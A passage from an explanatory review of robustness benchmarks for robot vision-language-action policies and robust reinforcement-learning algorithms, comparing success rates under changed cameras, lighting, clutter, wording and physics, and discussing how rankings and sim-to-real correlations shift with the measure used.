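| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 31.6 |

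Nominal success is a rough guide to success under change. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The rank correlation between the ten models' nominal success and their overall success on the finished benchmark of 10,030 changed tasks is 0.82, calculated from the published figures. Several of the models are variants of OpenVLA, so this figure rests on fewer than ten independent cases.

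Nominal success rates distinguish weak models from strong ones better than they distinguish strong models from each other. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera differ by only 0.1 percentage points under nominal conditions, but score 42.9 and 55.8 per cent on the benchmark. π0-FAST ranks eighth of ten under nominal conditions and fourth on the benchmark.

Policies trained on different data can also swap rank when the test scenes change. In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) built 80 simulated household tasks for a two-armed robot, with or without 6 to 15 extra objects in the robot's path. They trained one version of the model π0.5 only on uncluttered scenes and another only on cluttered ones, with 8,000 demonstrations each. On 12 of the tasks, the version trained on uncluttered scenes succeeded in 71 per cent of uncluttered runs and 24 per cent of cluttered ones. The version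 trained on cluttered scenes succeeded in 67 per cent and 55 per cent. An evaluator who tested only uncluttered scenes would therefore have chosen the version that did much worse in clutter.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about images and words

Li and colleagues also tested three policies with altered objects, images and instructions. The table below gives success rates in per cent. The first two columns cover all 80 tasks. The others cover 12 tasks of medium difficulty, with results averaged over cluttered and uncluttered scenes.

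| Policy | Uncluttered | Cluttered | 12 tasks, unchanged | New objects or surfaces | Altered images | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50 | 40 | 41 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| π0 | 60 | 47 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 44 |
| π0.5 | 70 | 61 | 65 | 65 | 69 | 58 |

Some researchers conclude that current policies are much more sensitive to the wording of an instruction than to what the camera sees. Fei and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their tests, changes in wording were among the least harmful and changes in camera position were among the most harmful.

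The size of the changes explains part of this disagreement. RoboPRO blurs images slightly, scales their brightness to between 0.4 and 1.8 times normal, or shifts them by up to five pixels. It never moves the camera to a new viewpoint, whereas LIBERO-Plus can move it far around the scene. A claim that a policy is "robust to visual changes" therefore means little unless it specifies the kind and size of the changes.

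The models also differ in how much they use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues removed it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to carry out the original task. Rewording an instruction does not affect a model that ignores it, so to test whether a model understands instructions, the evaluator also has to include some that require different behaviour.

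All three RoboPRO policies did slightly better with altered images, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to variation between runs. If each policy's success rate under unchanged conditions comes from 480 runs, as their protocol suggests, its standard error is about 2 percentage points. A rise of 3 or 4 points would then be weak evidence that altered images help, while the drops of 6 to 8 points with reworded instructions would be harder to explain by chance.

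### From one factor to another

In the LIBERO-Plus results, the rank correlation between success with a moved camera and success from a changed starting pose is only 0.09. UniVLA ranks first of the ten models from a new starting pose but seventh with a moved camera. The correlation is higher for related changes, reaching 0.82 between lighting and image noise, which both alter the picture without moving anything.

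Some models may tolerate a moved outside camera because they also have a wrist camera, which the test doesn't move and which still gives a familiar close-up view. When the outside camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera did 43 points better than the version without one, though it did 6.5 points worse from a changed starting pose. With the outside image blacked out completely, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs. If their tolerance does come from the wrist camera, a fault affecting both cameras would remove it.

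Newer models score higher overall but remain uneven. The best of the ten models tested in 2025 succeeded on 69.6 per cent of the benchmark, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its model. The table compares that model with ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) tested.

| Change | ΔWAM | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 87.8% | 80.0% |
| Starting pose | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera | 60.9% | 65.7% |
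| Lighting | 86.8% | 94.9% |

The model with the higher total does worse when the camera or the lighting changes. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had an even larger weakness, scoring about 70 per cent overall but only 9.8 per cent with a moved camera.

Training on varied conditions helps with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but its success rate with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

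*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 reinforcement-learning algorithms designed for robustness with six standard ones on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle-control tasks. Each of the 220 test conditions changed one factor, such as gravity, body shape or motor strength. Scores were scaled so that 0 usually represents a random policy and 100 a strong one. Both groups scored lower under larger changes, and the robust algorithms' average lead shrank from 10.3 points under the smallest changes to 5.1 under the largest.

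No algorithm led across all kinds of change. In a separate test with 22 conditions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the leaders among algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator were:

| Source of change | Leading algorithm | What its training varies |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as motor strength and pushes | DR-SAC | Physics |
| Delays | DR-SAC | Physics |
| Observations | ATLA-SA-PPO | Observations |
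| Actions | ATLA-SA-PPO | Observations |

Each algorithm performed best under the kind of change it was designed for and under one other kind. Among algorithms that learn from fixed recordings, which one performed best also depended on the source of change. Chen and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's intended purpose doesn't reliably predict where it does best. This comparison used one robot, so the ranking could differ on another task. In the CORE-RL tests described earlier, a car policy could likewise tolerate changes in mass and friction but still fail with noisy sensors.

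### Several changes at once

Tests that change one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. The satellite described earlier tolerated a large gain error at either input alone but became unstable when both inputs had 10 per cent errors in opposite directions.

For policies that sometimes fail even under nominal conditions, Fei and colleagues compare the combined success rate with a prediction. Let s be the success rate without changes, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then

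s₁₂ = s₁·s₂ / s.

OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded in 97.1 per cent of nominal runs, 85.8 per cent with changed lighting and 76.7 per cent with image noise. The formula predicts 67.8 per cent with both changes. Their *compositionality gap* is

(s·s₁₂ − s₁·s₂) / (s + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²,

which is negative when the combined rate is below the prediction. They tested pairs drawn from six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs per pair, and report a consistently negative gap. Multiplying the single-factor results would therefore have made OpenVLA-OFT look better than it was. They tested only this model and only pairs, so the size of the error for other policies or for three changes is unknown.

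Chen and colleagues combined more factors. For Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the body, added noise to the motor commands and delayed each action by one or two steps. For Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal, they changed the physics, sensor noise and timing, and moved the goal by 0.25 metres. They tested ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, the strongest algorithm that learns from recordings. On both tasks, the combined changes lowered scores more than any single source of change did, and both algorithms fell below half their nominal scores.

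Changes in physics did the most damage on both the locomotion and pushing tasks, but the second most harmful type of change differed. In locomotion, where a late action can cause a fall, delays came second and lowered the score by about two-thirds. On the pushing task, moving the goal came second and lowered the score by about a quarter. An evaluator with time to test only a few combinations of changes could start with the changes that were most harmful alone, but should also include some that looked harmless alone.

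### Rankings that change with the measure

In another test by Chen and colleagues, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside its training range. Policies trained with DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both opened it in about 99.6 per cent of runs. SPiDR-PPO stayed within a budget for joint strain in 84 per cent of runs, while DR-PPO never did. The difference between the policies therefore appears only when the requirement includes the budget.

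RoboPRO counts a run as a collision if the robot moves another object by more than 1 cm, turns it by more than 0.1 radians or keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. In clutter, π0.5's success rate falls from 61 to 48 per cent if only collision-free runs count, and π0's falls from 47 to 33. The ranking of the three policies stays the same on average. But in uncluttered scenes, X-VLA has both the lowest success rate and the fewest collisions, so a test of collisions alone would rank it first.

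Results also differ between rooms, which the average does not show. In uncluttered scenes, X-VLA is the best of the three in one kitchen, at 75 per cent, and by far the worst in the other, at 22 per cent. The overall ranking would therefore be of little use to an operator with only the first kind of kitchen.

Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MSK-Bench* that measures of success and robustness can conflict. They trained controllers for a simulated human body with 416 muscles on 22 tasks, including walking, climbing stairs and catching. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of success rate against perturbation strength, scaled from 0 to 100.

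| Measure | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| Tasks with at least one success | 16 | 22 |
| Robustness to action noise | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Robustness to observation noise | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Robustness to changes in muscle strength | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Average robustness | 41.6 | 43.7 |

DynSyn-SAC succeeds more often on average, but DepRL has the higher average robustness. The area under the success curve starts at zero perturbation, so both high nominal success and a slow decline increase it, and two controllers can have the same area for different reasons. The average robustness also depends on weighting the three kinds of perturbation equally. DynSyn-SAC would rank first if observation noise had more than about half the weight. Ou and colleagues caution that their results do not imply statistical dominance.

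The choice of baseline can change a ranking. One family of methods in RobustRLlib learns from recordings with the help of a model that generates possible futures. It beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, the largest lead of any family. Its lead over the algorithm its methods build on was only 2.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Most of the 9.8-point lead may therefore have come from a good starting algorithm.

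### From simulation to hardware

All the results so far come from simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares simulated and real results for five VLA policies on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 runs on a real robot arm. The table gives the rank correlation between the policies' simulated and real performance.

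| Simulator | Images | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |

VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real runs when instructions were reworded, but its ranking for altered images was unrelated to the real one. A simulator validated for one kind of change can therefore mislead about another. The correlations are uncertain with only five policies, since two random rankings of five have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time. The real ranking is uncertain too, because each policy had about 45 real runs per kind of change, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points near a 50 per cent success rate.

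On the real robot, the policies' rankings also depended on the kind of change. The policy GR00T N1.7 came first with altered images and fourth with reworded instructions. π0.5 came first for every change except altered images.

The study also found that, on the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by new layouts, and altered images did the least. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena, new layouts did the most harm, so an engineer relying on it might have tried to fix the wrong weakness.

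Fine-tuning the policies on a small amount of data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. According to the study, too much fine-tuning can fit a policy to fixed movements and hide how badly it generalises. REALM was also chosen because it agreed with the real results, so testing new policies would be a fairer check of the improvement.

Other comparisons are more favourable. *REALM* (2025), which introduced that simulator, reports consistently high correlation between simulated and real progress on tasks, including under individual changes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, based on 752 real-world tasks from another project. Its error bars are larger for opening and closing things.

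A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) ran the same policies on a robot and in a simulated reconstruction of its surroundings. The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests, but in all cases but one its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Such a simulator can help an engineer choose between two policies, but its error is too large to show whether the chosen policy fails in fewer than 5 per cent of real runs.

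### Objections to the tests

The most obvious objection is that designers choose the size of each change. Fei and colleagues respond by sorting their tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on how often four models succeed on them. This shows which tasks are hard for current models, but not how likely those tasks are to come up in use. Success also declines from level to level partly because success rates define the levels.

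Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on inserting a battery into a computer mouse, with perturbations that included four levels each of delay and command error. They set the second level to the values they measured on the real robot, 83 milliseconds and 0.020 radians, so readers can see which levels are milder than the hardware's own delay and error and which are more severe.

The same test confirms that, for camera images, the amount of pixel change is a poor measure of how much a perturbation will reduce performance. The strongest blur reduced the policy's performance to a third of its nominal level, while a brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much barely reduced it. Performance was measured by how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, so a policy that scored poorly might still have completed the task in another way.

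Performance doesn't always fall steadily as a perturbation grows. In RoboPRO, most of the drop came with the first six extra objects, and adding up to nine more made little difference. A test with only 6 to 15 extra objects would show an almost flat curve and could give the impression that clutter hardly matters.

A second objection is that LIBERO-Plus usually tests only one version of each published model, so it cannot show how much retraining would change the result. Its many tasks reduce only the sampling error for that version. RobustRLlib trains five policies per algorithm in its main comparison and runs each 20 times per condition, so its results depend less on one lucky training run.

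Differences in training can also make a comparison uneven. ATLA-SA-PPO had about five million training steps, compared with two million for standard PPO. Chen and colleagues reply that the algorithm's original paper used the same pairing. That makes the result comparable with earlier work, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of longer training. DR-SAC trained on the walking and running tasks with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The mildest tests of those factors use exactly 0.9 and 1.1, which are at the edge of DR-SAC's training conditions and outside those of standard SAC.

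Another objection to combined changes is that the combination may never occur. Chen and colleagues base their combinations on published work on transferring policies from simulation to real robots. For Hopper, mass varies between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, which is plausible for a robot carrying a load. For Pusher, the mass of the arm's parts varies between 0.03 and 32 times normal, and joint damping reaches 1,800 times normal. An arm that fails under those conditions may still work under every combination it would meet in a factory.
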